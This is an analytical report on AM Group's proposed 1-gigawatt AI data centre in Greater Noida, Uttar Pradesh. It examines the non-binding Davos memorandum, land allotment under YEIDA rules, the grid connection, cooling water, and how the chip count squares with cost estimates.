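# AM Green's $25 billion, 1-gigawatt AI data centre plan in Uttar Pradesh

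## The memorandum and the parties to it

AM Green, a Hyderabad energy company that now mostly calls itself AM Group, signed a memorandum of understanding (MoU) with the government of Uttar Pradesh, a state in northern India, on 20 January 2026 at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. Invest UP, the state's investment promotion agency, signed for the government. The two sides propose an AI data centre in the Greater Noida region, on the south-eastern edge of greater Delhi.

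AM Group (2026) set out the terms in a press release the next day. The centre is to have a capacity of 1 gigawatt (GW), hold about 500,000 "latest high-performance chipsets" and cost about $25 billion. The first capacity is due in 2028 and the full gigawatt by 2030. Wind, solar and pumped storage are to supply carbon-free electricity around the clock. Pumped storage uses spare power to pump water uphill, then releases the water through turbines when power is short. AM Group hopes to serve hyperscalers (companies that run cloud computing worldwide), laboratories that build the most capable AI models, ordinary businesses, and India's "sovereign AI" programmes, which aim to keep models and computing under national control. IANS's *AM Green Group signs MoU with Uttar Pradesh*, a news agency report from the day of the signing, gives the same figures.

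The January release did not give the size of the first capacity. Three weeks later, AM Group (2026) put it at 350 megawatts (MW), in two phases of 150 and 200 MW. Suresh Kumar Khanna, the state finance minister, said in Davos that India then had 1.6 GW of data centre capacity in total, according to ANI's *WEF 2026* (2026). On that figure, the full 1 GW project would add more than 60 per cent to the national total.

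### What a gigawatt of data centre means

A data centre is a building or campus that houses computers and supplies them with electricity, cooling and network connections. The industry measures a data centre's size in units of power because power limits how many chips it can run. The usual measure is critical IT load, the power available to the computing equipment. Cooling and electrical losses take additional power, so a centre with a gigawatt of IT load has to draw more than a gigawatt. AM Group does not define its phrase "1 GW of compute capacity", but it seems to mean IT load.

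In November 2026 the Singapore operator STTGDC opened a 22 MW data centre in Noida, the city next to Greater Noida. AM Group's plan is about 45 times that size. Makhana Mornings' *STTGDC’s Noida opening puts the next stage of AI infrastructure in focus* (2026) explained that the 22 MW describes what the building can power, and that the AI service comes later. According to the article, the cloud company Neysa plans to install up to 9,000 processors there in a first phase and to go live from the first quarter of 2027. Before a service can run, the chips, network and software have to be installed and tested. A promise of "first capacity in 2028" could therefore refer to the opening of the building or the start of the service. AM Group's February wording, that 350 MW of "compute capacity" will "come online", suggests the start of the service.

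The chips are mostly GPUs, processors that carry out many simple calculations at the same time. One of their two jobs is training, in which they run a model over huge amounts of text or other data, compare its predictions with what comes next, and adjust the model's billions of internal numbers to reduce the error. Thousands of chips work on a single training run, which can last for weeks or months, and they need to be close together because they constantly exchange results. Their distance from the eventual users matters little.

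Serving a model, or inference, starts once training has fixed those numbers. The chips take in a user's request and compute the answer one token at a time, a token typically being a short word or part of one. The workload rises and falls with the number of people using the model, and sellers can charge by the token. AM Group wants to do both training and serving. The services in its February statement range from renting out blocks of hardware ("AI Pods as a Service") to selling the output itself ("Tokens as a Service").

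### AM Group, and why an energy company wants to sell tokens

Anil Kumar Chalamalasetty and Mahesh Kolli founded Greenko, one of India's larger renewable power companies, and then set up AM Green to make industrial products from carbon-free electricity. Chalamalasetty is now AM Group's chairman and Kolli is its president. The main product is to be ammonia, but the group also plans to make aluminium, caustic soda, methanol and aviation fuel.

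The signatory appears under several names. Indian agencies reporting from Davos, and Invest UP itself, called it "AM Green Group", while the company's own release used "AM Group" and the abbreviation AMG. AM Green was formerly Greenko ZeroC, according to NS Energy, a trade publication. Its ammonia subsidiary is AM Green Ammonia, and an affiliate, AM AI Labs, also written AMG AI Labs, handles the AI business. In January AM Group described itself as "promoted by founders of Greenko Group", which makes the two sister companies. In February it added that it holds its Indian generation and storage business through Greenko Energy Holdings. This closer tie better supports its promise to run the data centre on power it owns.

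In the January release Chalamalasetty called the move into AI "a natural extension of our technology-first approach". The commercial logic is clearer from a comparison with the group's ammonia business. Green ammonia is made by using renewable electricity to split water, then combining the hydrogen with nitrogen from the air. Because ammonia can be shipped, a company can in effect sell cheap Indian wind and solar power in Germany or Japan. It might also sell cheap electricity abroad as AI tokens, sent by fibre-optic cable. The group's own phrases, "electron to intelligent token" in January and "photon to token" in February, describe that conversion of power into a product. Both businesses also benefit from steady power, since their expensive equipment earns nothing while idle, but wind and sun alone do not provide it. For its first ammonia plant the group arranged 1,300 MW around the clock,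 more than the data centre's nominal gigawatt.

AM Group says it aims to make the "lowest cost, most efficient AI tokens on the planet". It argues that it can do so by owning the power plants, buildings, chips and software and adjusting each to suit the others, whereas a rival that owns only one layer has to buy the rest at market prices.

How well the analogy holds depends on electricity's share of a token's cost. Electricity is the largest cost in making hydrogen from water, so the producer with the cheapest power has most of the advantage. The largest cost in an AI data centre is the chips, which AM Group has to buy from the same few suppliers as everybody else and which go out of date within years. Cheap power still helps, and having a large block of power may help more, since many developers elsewhere are waiting for grid connections, but the advantage is smaller than the ammonia comparison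 suggests. The group also has to learn a new business. In its February statement, it credits its leadership team with more than 300 combined years of experience at firms such as Nvidia, AMD and Apple, but names no data centre that it has already built.

### The ammonia record

In his statement of 12 February 2026, Chalamalasetty instead cited ammonia as the precedent. He said AM Group had set out to deliver the "lowest cost molecules in the world, and we are ...". The group had not yet produced any green ammonia at its first large plant, and under its latest schedule it will not do so before 2028.

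The plant is at Kakinada, on the coast of Andhra Pradesh in south-eastern India. In August 2024 AM Green Ammonia (2024) announced its final investment decision, a commitment to fund construction. It had bought an existing fertiliser works that year and planned to convert it to make a million tonnes of green ammonia annually, starting in the second half of 2026. *AM Green* (Rouwenhorst, 2026), an article for the Ammonia Energy Association, describes how contractors are dismantling the urea section and adapting the ammonia section to use hydrogen from electrolysers, which split water, instead of from natural gas.

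The start date has since moved by about two years. Two days before Chalamalasetty's statement, Polymerupdate's *AM Green’s Kakinada ammonia complex to be completed by end-2027* (2026) quoted a senior company official giving a target of September to October 2027. In March, Rouwenhorst, drawing on a presentation by AM Green staff, gave 2028 for the first commercial supply. By June, Gautam Reddy, chief executive of AM Green Ammonia, was aiming to commission half the plant in July 2028 and the other half six to nine months later, according to S&P Global's *Germany hydrogen rules, Japan auctions to spur ammonia trade* (2026). Reddy described the schedule as on track, which is accurate only relative to the new date. He also said that AM Green had adjusted its plans for two further sites, Kandla and Tuticorin, because European rules were arriving more slowly than it had expected. That makes the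 group's wider goal of 5 million tonnes a year by 2030 look unlikely.

Torgalkar (2026), in *Andhra fishermen fear loss of livelihood*, reported that fishing communities near Kakinada expect the plant to add to coastal pollution and drive fish further offshore. The July 2026 headline could mislead readers because it describes the plant as beginning operations. The summary beneath it calls the plant "proposed", and the company's dates rule out production by then.

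Still, the project has moved beyond an announcement. The group has awarded all the major contracts, according to Rouwenhorst, and in January 2026, just before Davos, it put up the first large piece of equipment. Dey (2026), in *AM Green Begins Construction of its 1.5 MTPA Green Ammonia Complex*, took that as the start of construction, about seventeen months after the investment decision. Uniper, a German energy company, agreed in January to buy up to 500,000 tonnes a year from 2028. In the autumn AM Green won a contract worth at least €585 million over ten years, for deliveries from 2029, in an auction that the German government funds through H2Global, according to the Ammonia Energy Association's *AM Green secures renewable ammonia offtake for 10 years* (2026). JERA, a Japanese power producer, signed a binding preliminary agreement in October for 70,000 tonnes a year over five years, which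 Rediff's *Landmark Deal* (2026) reported along with a commissioning date of "2028-29". The same month the Asian Development Bank and the Japanese government signed financing agreements for the plant that include a $100 million loan, according to Times of Oman's *India to build one of world’s largest green ammonia plants* (2026).

AM Group has shown that it can buy a site, win over serious lenders and customers, and begin building, but not that it can finish on time. If the Kakinada ammonia plant keeps to its present schedule, it will have taken nearly four years from investment decision to first output, even with an old plant to start from. AM Group gave itself under three years from the Davos signing to the data centre's first 350 MW. The comparison is loose, because data centres can be built faster than chemical plants. But both projects are now due in 2028, so AM Group cannot point to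 the ammonia plant as proof of delivery until about the time the data centre should be running.

### Invest UP and the Davos delegation

Invest UP, part of the state's infrastructure and industrial development department, works to attract investors to Uttar Pradesh and help them through the state's procedures. It coordinated the Davos trip, and Khanna led the delegation. According to Invest UP's *World Economic Forum 2026*, he went with Deepak Kumar, the state's industrial development commissioner; Amit Singh, an adviser to the chief minister's office; Inderjit Singh, the head of the state's renewable energy agency; and Vijay Kiran Anand, Invest UP's chief executive.

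The delegation signed many memoranda that week. The day before the AM Group signing, it agreed one with Sify Technologies for a ₹16 billion data centre in Noida and another for ₹80 billion of power plants burning crop waste, according to Invest UP's *Uttar Pradesh Signs Key MoUs at Davos 2026 to Boost Clean Energy* (2026). AM Group's $25 billion project is worth about ₹2.2 trillion, while the other deals and proposals to which Invest UP attached a rupee value add up to about ₹580 billion. The AM Group memorandum therefore accounts for nearly four-fifths of the total stated value. This gives the state an interest in describing it as settled, and Invest UP used the phrase "concrete commitments" in its account of the week.

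Two rupee figures have been reported for the project. Millennium Post's *AM Group inks MoU with 'Invest UP'*, which drew on state officials in February, gives ₹2.2 lakh crore and equates it with about $25 billion. That implies ₹88 to the dollar, close to the market rate at the time. In the ANI report from Davos, Khanna gave ₹2.7 lakh crore, which would equal $25 billion only at ₹108 to the dollar, well above the actual rate. He may have meant a larger project, as Voice&Data (2026), a trade magazine, wrote of "more than" $25 billion. Or he may have been giving a running total for the delegation, since AM Group's ₹2.2 lakh crore and the other deals together come to about ₹2.8 lakh crore. It is unclear from ANI's report which explanation is right. The company and the state have both used the dollar figure consistently, and the lower rupee figure matches it.

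### What the memorandum commits anyone to

A memorandum of understanding records what the parties intend to do. In the usual investment memorandum, a company states that it intends to invest a given sum, and a government agency states that it will help with land, permits and whatever incentives existing policy allows. Normally, neither side can sue if the company builds half as much or nothing, or if the land or subsidies never come. To decide whether a memorandum is binding, an Indian court would look beyond its title and ask whether the parties meant to be legally bound and whether the terms are definite enough to enforce. Some memoranda do contain a few binding clauses, on confidentiality for instance.

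Neither AM Group nor Invest UP reproduced the memorandum's text in its account of the signing. The public knows only the terms they announced, which leave open whether the memorandum has an expiry date, a penalty, or any promise by the state beyond general support. *AM Group To Establish 1GW Data Center Campus in Northern India* (Oladimeji, 2026) calls it "non-binding" without quoting a clause. That is very probably right, and it fits AM Group's later statement in February. The headline is that the group "commences development" of the hub, but the legal notice at the end states: "Specific projects and deployments will be subject to definitive agreements."

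Definitive agreements are enforceable contracts. For a data centre they would include a land lease, a grid connection, power supply contracts, chip orders, loans and commitments from customers to pay for capacity before it exists, which are perhaps the hardest to get early. Moving from an outline agreement to a definitive one can take more than a year. In August 2024, AM Group's ammonia business had only term sheets, which are outline agreements comparable to a memorandum, with Uniper and other buyers. It reached a long-term agreement with Uniper in January 2026.

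The January announcement also left it unclear who would run the data centre. Oladimeji noted that AM Group would supply the energy but might still look for a specialist operator. The February statement addressed this by saying that AM Group intends to own every layer, from the power plants to the software. It also reported a step beyond the memorandum. The Yamuna Expressway Industrial Development Authority, the state body that allots land in the area, had issued a letter of intent for the plots where the first two phases would be built.

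## The site: land, grid connection and water

### 289 acres in two sectors

On 12 February 2026 Rakesh Kumar Singh, chief executive of the Yamuna Expressway Industrial Development Authority (YEIDA), gave AM Group a letter of intent for 289 acres (about 117 hectares). YEIDA acquires land along the expressway that runs from Greater Noida towards Agra, divides it into numbered sectors and leases plots to companies. Rahul M (2026), in *Yogi Govt Clears Mega AI Data Hub On 289 Acres*, reported that 114 acres are in Sector 28 and 175 in Sector 8D. Both sectors are close to Noida International Airport.

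AM Group tied the 289 acres to the first two phases, which total 350 MW, while the state presents them as the site of the whole 1 GW hub, according to reports by Rahul M and Millennium Post. If AM Group is right, the site will hold about 1.2 MW an acre, and at that density the remaining 650 MW would need more than 500 further acres, for which nobody has announced a letter of intent. If the state is right, the site will hold about 3.5 MW an acre and the project needs no more land.

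The denser version is feasible on paper. YEIDA's *Allotment Under Data Center Park* (2024), which sets the rules for a group of plots in Sector 28, offers about five acres for a data centre of up to 40 MW, or as much as 8 MW an acre. The two accounts may also be compatible, since AM Group could put 350 MW on the land first and add the rest later. The plot sizes are roughly in proportion to the two phases, so the company may intend 150 MW for Sector 28 and 200 MW for Sector 8D, but neither side has confirmed this. Splitting the capacity this way would be a drawback for training, which needs its chips close together.

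Indian courts ordinarily treat a letter of intent as notice that a party plans to make a contract later. AM Group described this one as a step "towards allocation of land parcels" to its affiliate AM AI Labs, and gave no price, plot boundaries or expiry date. The word "clears" in the headline of Rahul M's article on the hub therefore overstates what the government has done.

### From letter of intent to building permission

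The 2024 scheme is the best public guide to the steps that must come next, and their order is likely to be much the same. YEIDA may agree different terms, because the scheme covered five plots of about two hectares each and the site AM AI Labs wants in the same sector is more than twenty times as large as any of them. Sector 8D will have its own price.

Plots in the scheme had a base price of about ₹14,000 a square metre. At that rate, 289 acres would cost about ₹16.4 billion ($186 million at ₹88 to the dollar), less than 1 per cent of the project's $25 billion. The actual price could be higher, because YEIDA raised its rates by about 4 per cent from April 2026, according to Realtynmore's *YEIDA Hikes Land Rates by 4% Across All Categories* (2026). It could be lower if the state grants a concession. The amounts below use ₹16.4 billion only as an illustration.

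**Application.** The scheme has no letter-of-intent stage. Ordinary applicants apply directly, while foreign investors and Fortune 500 companies go through Invest UP, and a state committee makes the final decision. AM Group's letter may have come from a process like the Invest UP one. An applicant deposits 10 per cent of the price (₹1.6 billion here) and submits a project report with its planned capacity, construction schedule and sources of funds. It must also show funding equal to the project's cost, from its owners, its existing business or loans that banks have approved in principle. That would be very difficult for a $25 billion hub. Applying for 350 MW at a time would make it easier, which may be one reason AM Group linked the land only to the first two phases. YEIDA scores the applications, invites applicants scoring at least 60 per cent to present their projects, and can reject any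 of them.

**Allotment letter and payment.** The allotment letter is the first document that gives a company a claim to a particular plot. The company then has 60 days to bring its payments up to 30 per cent of the price, about ₹4.9 billion. If it misses the deadline, YEIDA can cancel the allotment and keep the deposit, although in exceptional cases the chief executive may allow up to 120 more days at 13 per cent interest. The company pays the other 70 per cent in ten half-yearly instalments, with interest. The rate was 10 per cent in the 2024 scheme and 10.5 per cent from July 2025, according to a newer brochure from YEIDA (2026). YEIDA can also cancel the allotment if the company misses three instalments in a row.

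**Lease deed and possession.** YEIDA next sends a checklist, and the company has 60 days to sign the 90-year lease deed. By then it must have paid the 30 per cent and a year's rent, which is 2.5 per cent of the price, or about ₹410 million. It takes possession on the day it signs. It can delay signing by up to 180 days for a charge. The company can get permission to mortgage the plot only after making the 30 per cent payment, and YEIDA keeps the first claim on the land for any unpaid dues.

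**Building permission.** After taking possession of the land, the company still needs YEIDA's written approval of its building plans before it can start construction. It must also obtain environmental and fire clearances and its own electricity, water and sewer connections. Because the site is close to an airport, the aviation authorities will probably have to approve the height of the buildings too, which could limit how much computing power fits on each acre.

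The company has 48 months from signing the lease to finish building and start operating. YEIDA asks for proof, including equipment bills and a first sales invoice. It can grant six months' grace and, in exceptional circumstances, two more years if the company pays penalties. If the company still misses the deadline, YEIDA can cancel the lease, keep 20 per cent of the price (₹3.3 billion) and take back the plot and everything built on it without compensation.

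These deadlines are much looser than AM Group's own. If the lease were signed in mid-2027, the first deadline would fall in mid-2031, so YEIDA could not penalise the company under these terms for missing its 2028 target. A forfeit of ₹3.3 billion is also not large for a project of this size. The rules make it costly to abandon a half-finished building but do little to stop a company from holding land while it looks for money and customers.

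YEIDA's record with housing developers gives some idea of how it applies such rules. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), examined 29 companies that held YEIDA land for residential townships. CAG's *Allotment of Properties* found that 16 of them had surrendered their plots or had their allotments cancelled. The other 13 projects were all badly late, and 12 of those companies owed YEIDA a combined ₹41.9 billion. The failure rate is a weak guide to data centres because housing developers depend on selling flats, but the record shows that an allotment doesn't guarantee a finished project and that YEIDA has let large debts build up.

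The project still has to raise most of its money, and AM Group expects "significant foreign direct investment". Another clause bars the owners from transferring more than 49 per cent of the shares they held at the time of allotment until the data centre is running. A foreign investor that wanted control would therefore have to come in before the allotment or wait until the site was operating. Under a further clause, if a court later awards more compensation to the farmers who sold or lost the land, YEIDA charges the lessee a proportionate share of the extra cost.

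That risk is real in this area. CAG's *Acquisition of Land* found that YEIDA had repeatedly, and without acceptable justification, used an urgency procedure that denied landowners their right to a hearing, and that long delays followed anyway. YEIDA is still buying land. In March it set aside about ₹80 billion for this, two-thirds of its annual budget, and in August its board raised the price it pays farmers by 6 per cent, to ₹4,558 a square metre, according to Realtynmore's *Yamuna Expressway Authority Revenue Surges 90 Percent* (2026). AM Group has not said whether YEIDA already owns all of the 289 acres.

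### How far the land has got

The letter of intent is the last step on public record. By early December 2026 there were no reports, in English or Hindi, of an allotment letter or a lease for AM AI Labs. The company could have received one without an announcement, but YEIDA usually publicises even small allotments.

One week after the AM Group ceremony, Singh gave B.K. Sales Corporation an allotment letter for a ₹4 billion data centre on five acres, according to Rahul M's *Hyperscale Data Center To Be Built On Yamuna Expressway* (2026). AM Group had not received one for its ₹2.2 trillion project. In May the state's chief minister, Yogi Adityanath, handed out 17 more allotment letters, according to Business Today's *Yogi hands allotment letters to 17 firms* (2026). Power Line's *Uttar Pradesh secures over Rs 50 billion investment commitments in YEIDA region* (2026) put the total investment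 at just over ₹50 billion, nearly all of it for two solar factories, so AM Group's hub cannot have been included at anything near its announced value. In October YEIDA allotted five industrial plots for projects worth ₹4.5 billion, three of them for clothing manufacturers, according to Jagran's *यमुना प्राधिकरण की बड़ी पहल* (2026).

Accounts of the YEIDA board's August meeting, by Realtynmore and in The Pioneer's *YEIDA board meeting* (2026), list a Taiwanese industrial zone, a pharmaceutical cluster and a stadium, but no data centre. An allotment to AM AI Labs might not appear in such a list, because a committee could make it instead of the board. In 2023, a committee under YEIDA's then chief executive allotted data centre plots in Sector 28 to two Indian companies, Sify and Jackson, according to Outlook Business' *Sify, Jackson Get Land For Data Centres Near Noida Airport*.

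AM Group's larger plot is supposed to be in Sector 8D. In September, YEIDA was still looking for a consultant to design the roads, sewers, drinking water and electricity supply for Sectors 8 and 8D, the Hindi daily Jagran (2026) reported. The consultant has to draw up plans before YEIDA can hire contractors, so the network is unlikely to be finished before 2028.

The same article describes the two sectors as a manufacturing hub for solar equipment, vehicles and electronics. In Sector 8D, it lists the tractor maker CNH with 100 acres, a smaller allottee and "various companies". It does not name AM Group, although a 175-acre allotment would have been larger than either of the named plots. The omission suggests that YEIDA had not yet allotted the land, rather than that it had withdrawn the letter of intent, because a list of allottees would leave out a company that had only a letter of intent.

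Sector 28 is further along, with data centre allotments going back to 2023, but the work there is not complete. Moneycontrol Hindi's *Noida Airport* (2026), from November, lists a data centre park among the projects still in preparation around the airport.

The schedule is tight, but 2028 is still possible. If YEIDA issued an allotment letter in January 2027 and AM AI Labs took all the time that the 2024 scheme allows without penalty, the company would pay by March and sign the lease around June. It would then have about eighteen months to get its plans approved, build, install the chips and test them before the end of 2028. Experienced developers have built large data centres in that time, but they usually had the power connection arranged before they started.

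### Connecting to the grid

Even if AM Group generates all of the hub's electricity itself, the power has to reach Greater Noida over the public grid. A reasonable allowance for cooling and electrical losses in a hot climate is 30 per cent of the computing load. With that allowance, the first 350 MW of computing needs a connection of about 455 MW, and the full gigawatt needs 1.3 GW.

Ordinary industrial lines cannot carry that much power. Large users take a three-phase supply, in which the current is roughly the power divided by 1.73 times the voltage. Delivering 455 MW at 33,000 volts (33 kV), a common voltage for factories, would take almost 8,000 amperes, compared with about 1,200 at 220 kV. Because the heat lost in a wire rises with the square of the current, the same wire would lose about one forty-fourth as much energy at the higher voltage.

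The first two phases could therefore connect at 220 kV, particularly if each has its own site. The full gigawatt would more naturally connect at 400 kV. In either case, the data centre needs substations, where transformers lower the voltage in stages to a level its equipment can use. It also needs at least two incoming circuits so that it keeps running if one fails. A common transformer size on India's 400 kV network handles about 500 megavolt-amperes, which is a little under 500 MW of useful power. One transformer could barely carry the first 455 MW, so a careful design would have two in case one fails. The full project would need three in use and a fourth in reserve.

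A company that wants this much power can apply to Uttar Pradesh's transmission company. Users of 50 MW or more can instead apply to connect directly to the interstate network through the Central Transmission Utility, the national body that plans that network. AM Group has reason to prefer the interstate route because much of its generation is in other states. The utility's engineers model the grid to check whether it could carry the new load even if a line or transformer failed. They then specify the connection and any reinforcement of the wider network. The applicant signs an agreement and gives financial guarantees, and contractors start building. Government inspectors check the equipment before it is switched on.

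Chips training an AI model compute and pause together, so a large training run can raise or lower the data centre's power demand by tens of megawatts within seconds. Grid operators may ask for batteries or other equipment on site to smooth these swings.

In India, a new high-voltage substation and its lines usually take two to three years to complete after approval. Contractors can build the substation fairly quickly, but the lines take longer because they cross many people's land, and each owner can object or hold out for more compensation. Large transformers can also take a year or more to arrive, and data centre developers around the world are competing for them. If AM Group obtained approval in early 2027, its connection would, on the usual timetable, be ready between early 2029 and early 2030, after its target date for the first 350 MW.

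The data centre could connect to the grid sooner if a nearby substation has spare capacity. The region is well placed because Greater Noida already has a substation operating at 765 kV, the highest alternating-current voltage in regular use in India. A short line from an existing substation could be ready in 2028. That depends on how much of the spare capacity is already committed to the airport, the new factories and other data centres.

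AM Group named no substation, voltage or connection date in its February statement. The electricity work that YEIDA wants designed for Sector 8D is part of a general network for a manufacturing district, so it is probably not the data centre's grid connection. Under YEIDA's 2024 scheme, each lessee arranges and pays for its own connection. An approved grid application would be better evidence of progress than the letter of intent, because it would fix the amount of power, the place and the date.

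### Cooling and water

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a gigawatt of computing produces about a gigawatt of heat. AM Group says its design includes liquid cooling. Usually, pumps push a liquid through metal plates that sit on the chips. The liquid absorbs the heat, passes it through a heat exchanger to a second loop, which contains water, and returns to the chips. Both loops are closed and need only occasional topping up.

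The heaviest use of water comes when the building gets rid of the heat. An evaporative cooling tower does this by evaporating some of the water, about 1.5 litres for each kilowatt-hour of heat. If the centre ran at full load and removed all its heat in this way, the first 350 MW would evaporate about 13 million litres a day and the full gigawatt about 36 million. Indian planners commonly allow 135 litres a day for each city resident, so 36 million litres would be the domestic supply of about 270,000 people. The towers would need perhaps a quarter more water, because operators have to flush out the salts that evaporation leaves behind.

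Dry coolers use almost no water. They work like a car's radiator, with fans blowing outside air over pipes of warm water. They cannot cool the water below the air temperature, which can reach 45°C on summer afternoons around Delhi. Some recent AI chips tolerate cooling water at about that temperature, so dry cooling is more practical for them than for older machines. On the hottest days, though, the operator might still have to run chillers (large refrigeration units) or spray water on the coolers. Both the fans and the chillers use extra electricity. A company that expects unusually cheap power has more reason than most to use it to save water, but doing so requires a larger grid connection.

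AM Group has not said which cooling method it will use, so its water demand could range from a small fraction of 36 million litres a day to somewhat more than that. Its February statement did not name a water source. Rahul M's report mentions "specialized cooling technologies" only as a local industry that the hub might encourage.

Groundwater is a poor source for the larger amounts. The water table around Noida and Greater Noida has been falling for years as the cities have grown. Uttar Pradesh requires industrial users to get a permit to pump groundwater, and it restricts new wells most tightly where pumping already exceeds what rain and rivers replace. A data centre that needed tens of millions of litres a day would more plausibly use canal water or treated sewage. Treated sewage suits cooling towers well, but Sector 8D has no finished sewer network, so the supply would have to come by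 pipeline from treatment plants elsewhere.

The environmental clearance should settle some of these questions. Indian rules require it for building projects with more than 20,000 square metres of floor space, which even the first phase would almost certainly exceed. The developer must state in its application how much water it will use, where the water will come from and what will happen to the waste.

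## What one gigawatt, 500,000 chips and $25 billion imply

AM Group's plan for 1 gigawatt and 500,000 chips works out to 2 kilowatts (kW) per chip. The $25 billion works out to $25 million per megawatt, or $50,000 per chip, which has to pay for a share of the land, buildings and power equipment as well as the chip.

Two kilowatts per chip is about right for the chips Nvidia mainly sold in 2025, before AM Group signed the memorandum, but too little for those it is likely to sell in 2028. The $25 billion looks too low for either generation.

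### Two kilowatts per chip

A GPU and the fast memory packed beside it use most of the power in a server. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated the additional power needed in data centres built with Nvidia's GB200 systems, which belong to the Blackwell generation. The rest of the server, including storage, the links between GPUs and the host processor that feeds them data, adds 53 per cent to the power of the GPUs. Network switches and other shared computing equipment add 14 per cent to that total, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses add another 40 per cent at peak. Multiplying the three (1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4) gives 2.44, so a GPU that draws 1 kW adds 2.44 kW to the site's demand.

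AM Group has not said whether its gigawatt is IT load or total draw. The 2 kW per chip leaves about 1.15 kW for the GPU itself if the gigawatt is IT load (2 ÷ 1.53 ÷ 1.14), but only 0.82 kW if it is total draw (2 ÷ 2.44).

AM Group's figure of 500,000 chips fits a gigawatt of IT load well if the chips are Blackwells. A Blackwell rack draws up to about 120 kW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure*, and holds 72 GPUs. That is 1.67 kW per GPU, or 1.9 kW with the network outside the rack. A gigawatt of IT load would therefore run about 526,000 GPUs, while a gigawatt of total draw would run only about 376,000. This is some evidence that AM Group meant IT load and based its chip count on Blackwell hardware.

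The next generation, Vera Rubin, is already on the market and brought Nvidia $20 billion in a single quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). A Vera Rubin rack also has 72 GPUs, along with 36 host processors, but Nvidia rates it at 227 kW at full power, or 3.2 kW per GPU before any outside network or cooling. In a more efficient setting, the rack draws about 190 kW according to Hashrate Index, or 2.6 kW per GPU.

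Power per GPU varies more between designs for whole sites, because they are based on different assumptions about how often every rack runs at full power. *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, from the server maker Supermicro, puts 1,152 GPUs in 5 MW, or 4.3 kW each, which would put 230,000 in a gigawatt. Nvidia fits 40,000 into a 100 MW site, or 2.5 kW each, which would put 400,000 in a gigawatt. It does this with software that limits the power of individual GPUs and moves unused power from one group of racks to another. The company says this allows up to 40 per cent more GPUs on the same site power.

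The Greater Noida hub would have trouble matching Nvidia's figure. The full gain depends on cooling the racks with water at 45°C, and Nvidia warns in its guide that a hot site, such as one in Arizona, may need chillers for part of the year, which leaves less power for the computers. Nvidia also expects less spare power when the chips are training models than when they are serving them, and AM Group wants to do both. Even with the full gain, the hub would be 100,000 chips short of the number in the memorandum.

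The later plans of AM Group's founders are a better guide. AM Intelligence, an AI infrastructure company set up by the founders of Greenko, had ordered about 29,000 Rubin GPUs for 100 MW of capacity by October 2026, according to Rediff's *AM Intelligence To Invest Over $20 Billion In AI Data Centres* (2026). That is 3.4 kW each, about 70 per cent more than the memorandum's figures imply. Its first order, in August, was for 9,000 GPUs in 30 MW, or 3.3 kW each, according to Entrepreneur India's *AM Intelligence to Deploy One of Asia's First NVIDIA Vera Rubin Clusters* (2026). Both orders are close to Nvidia's figure without the 40 per cent gain, about 28,600 GPUs in 100 MW. At AM Intelligence's density, a gigawatt would hold about 290,000 GPUs.

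The figure of 500,000 could still be correct, though AM Group has not confirmed any of the possible explanations. It may have counted the dies, or pieces of silicon, inside each GPU. A Rubin GPU contains two large processor dies, so 290,000 GPUs would contain 580,000. Nvidia has also counted this way. The "576" in the name of a rack due in 2027 refers to dies, and DatacenterDynamics reported that each GPU in it has four. AM Group may also plan to use smaller chips from other makers. Its February statement describes a mixed fleet of "GPUs and other accelerators", some of which need much less than 2 kW. But in its January release, AM Group promised the "latest high-performance" hardware, which uses more power with each generation.

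### What a gigawatt costs

The consultancy McKinsey estimated in April 2025 that the world would need $5.2 trillion for 125 GW of new AI capacity by 2030, or $41.6 billion per gigawatt. According to *GPU Cost per kW_IT*, a set of unsigned research notes, McKinsey assigned 60 per cent of this to chips and computing hardware, 25 per cent to power and cooling, and 15 per cent to land and site work.

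Bernstein, an investment research firm, based its estimates on the price of a rack. In November 2025 it estimated the cost of a gigawatt of Blackwell systems at about $35 billion, as Investing.com reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Each rack came to $5.9 million, of which $3.4 million was for computing hardware and $2.5 million for the physical infrastructure around it. By June 2026 it had raised its Blackwell estimate to about $40.5 billion and put a gigawatt of Vera Rubin at $47.3 billion, according to Wallstreetcn's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨* (2026). The Vera Rubin estimate consists of 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each and $15 billion for land, buildings and plant.

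| Cost of 1 GW, in billions of dollars | Chips and computing equipment | Electrical and cooling plant | Land and building | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, April 2025 | 24.8 | 10.4 | 6.4 | 41.6 |
| Bernstein, November 2025 (Blackwell) | 20.2 | 14.8, with land and building | in previous column | 35.0 |
| Bernstein, June 2026 (Vera Rubin) | 32.3 | 15.0, with land and building | in previous column | 47.3 |

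Electrical equipment is usually the largest non-computing cost. *Terrestrial Data Center Infrastructure Cost*, another set of unsigned notes, puts transformers, switchgear, backup batteries and generators at $4 billion to $8 billion per gigawatt, the land and building at $2.5 billion to $4 billion, and cooling at $1.5 billion or more. These are rough American figures from a weak source, but their central total of $12.5 billion is not far from Bernstein's $15 billion.

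The lowest recent estimate comes from *Everything that is built around the chips*, by the Indian investment platform Groww. It puts the building and its systems at $11.3 million per megawatt, or about 40 per cent of the total. That implies a total of about $28 million per megawatt, not much above AM Group's $25 million. But it leaves only $17 million per megawatt for chips and servers, about half of Bernstein's figure for Vera Rubin racks.

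In Bernstein's breakdown of a rack, a Rubin GPU alone costs about $55,000, more than AM Group's entire budget of $50,000 per chip, which also has to cover memory, servers and buildings. The rack's 72 GPUs come to $3.96 million. Memory and storage add about $3.2 million, networking $1.3 million, and host processors, cooling and power supplies about $0.5 million. The full rack costs $9.1 million, or $126,000 per GPU, and including the site raises that to about $185,000.

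The memory price is the least certain part of the estimate. Bernstein assumed that the fast memory beside the GPU would cost about $53 a gigabyte in 2027, roughly three times its price in June 2026. Earlier press reports, based on older memory prices, had put the rack at about $8 million. At that price, a gigawatt would still cost more than $43 billion.

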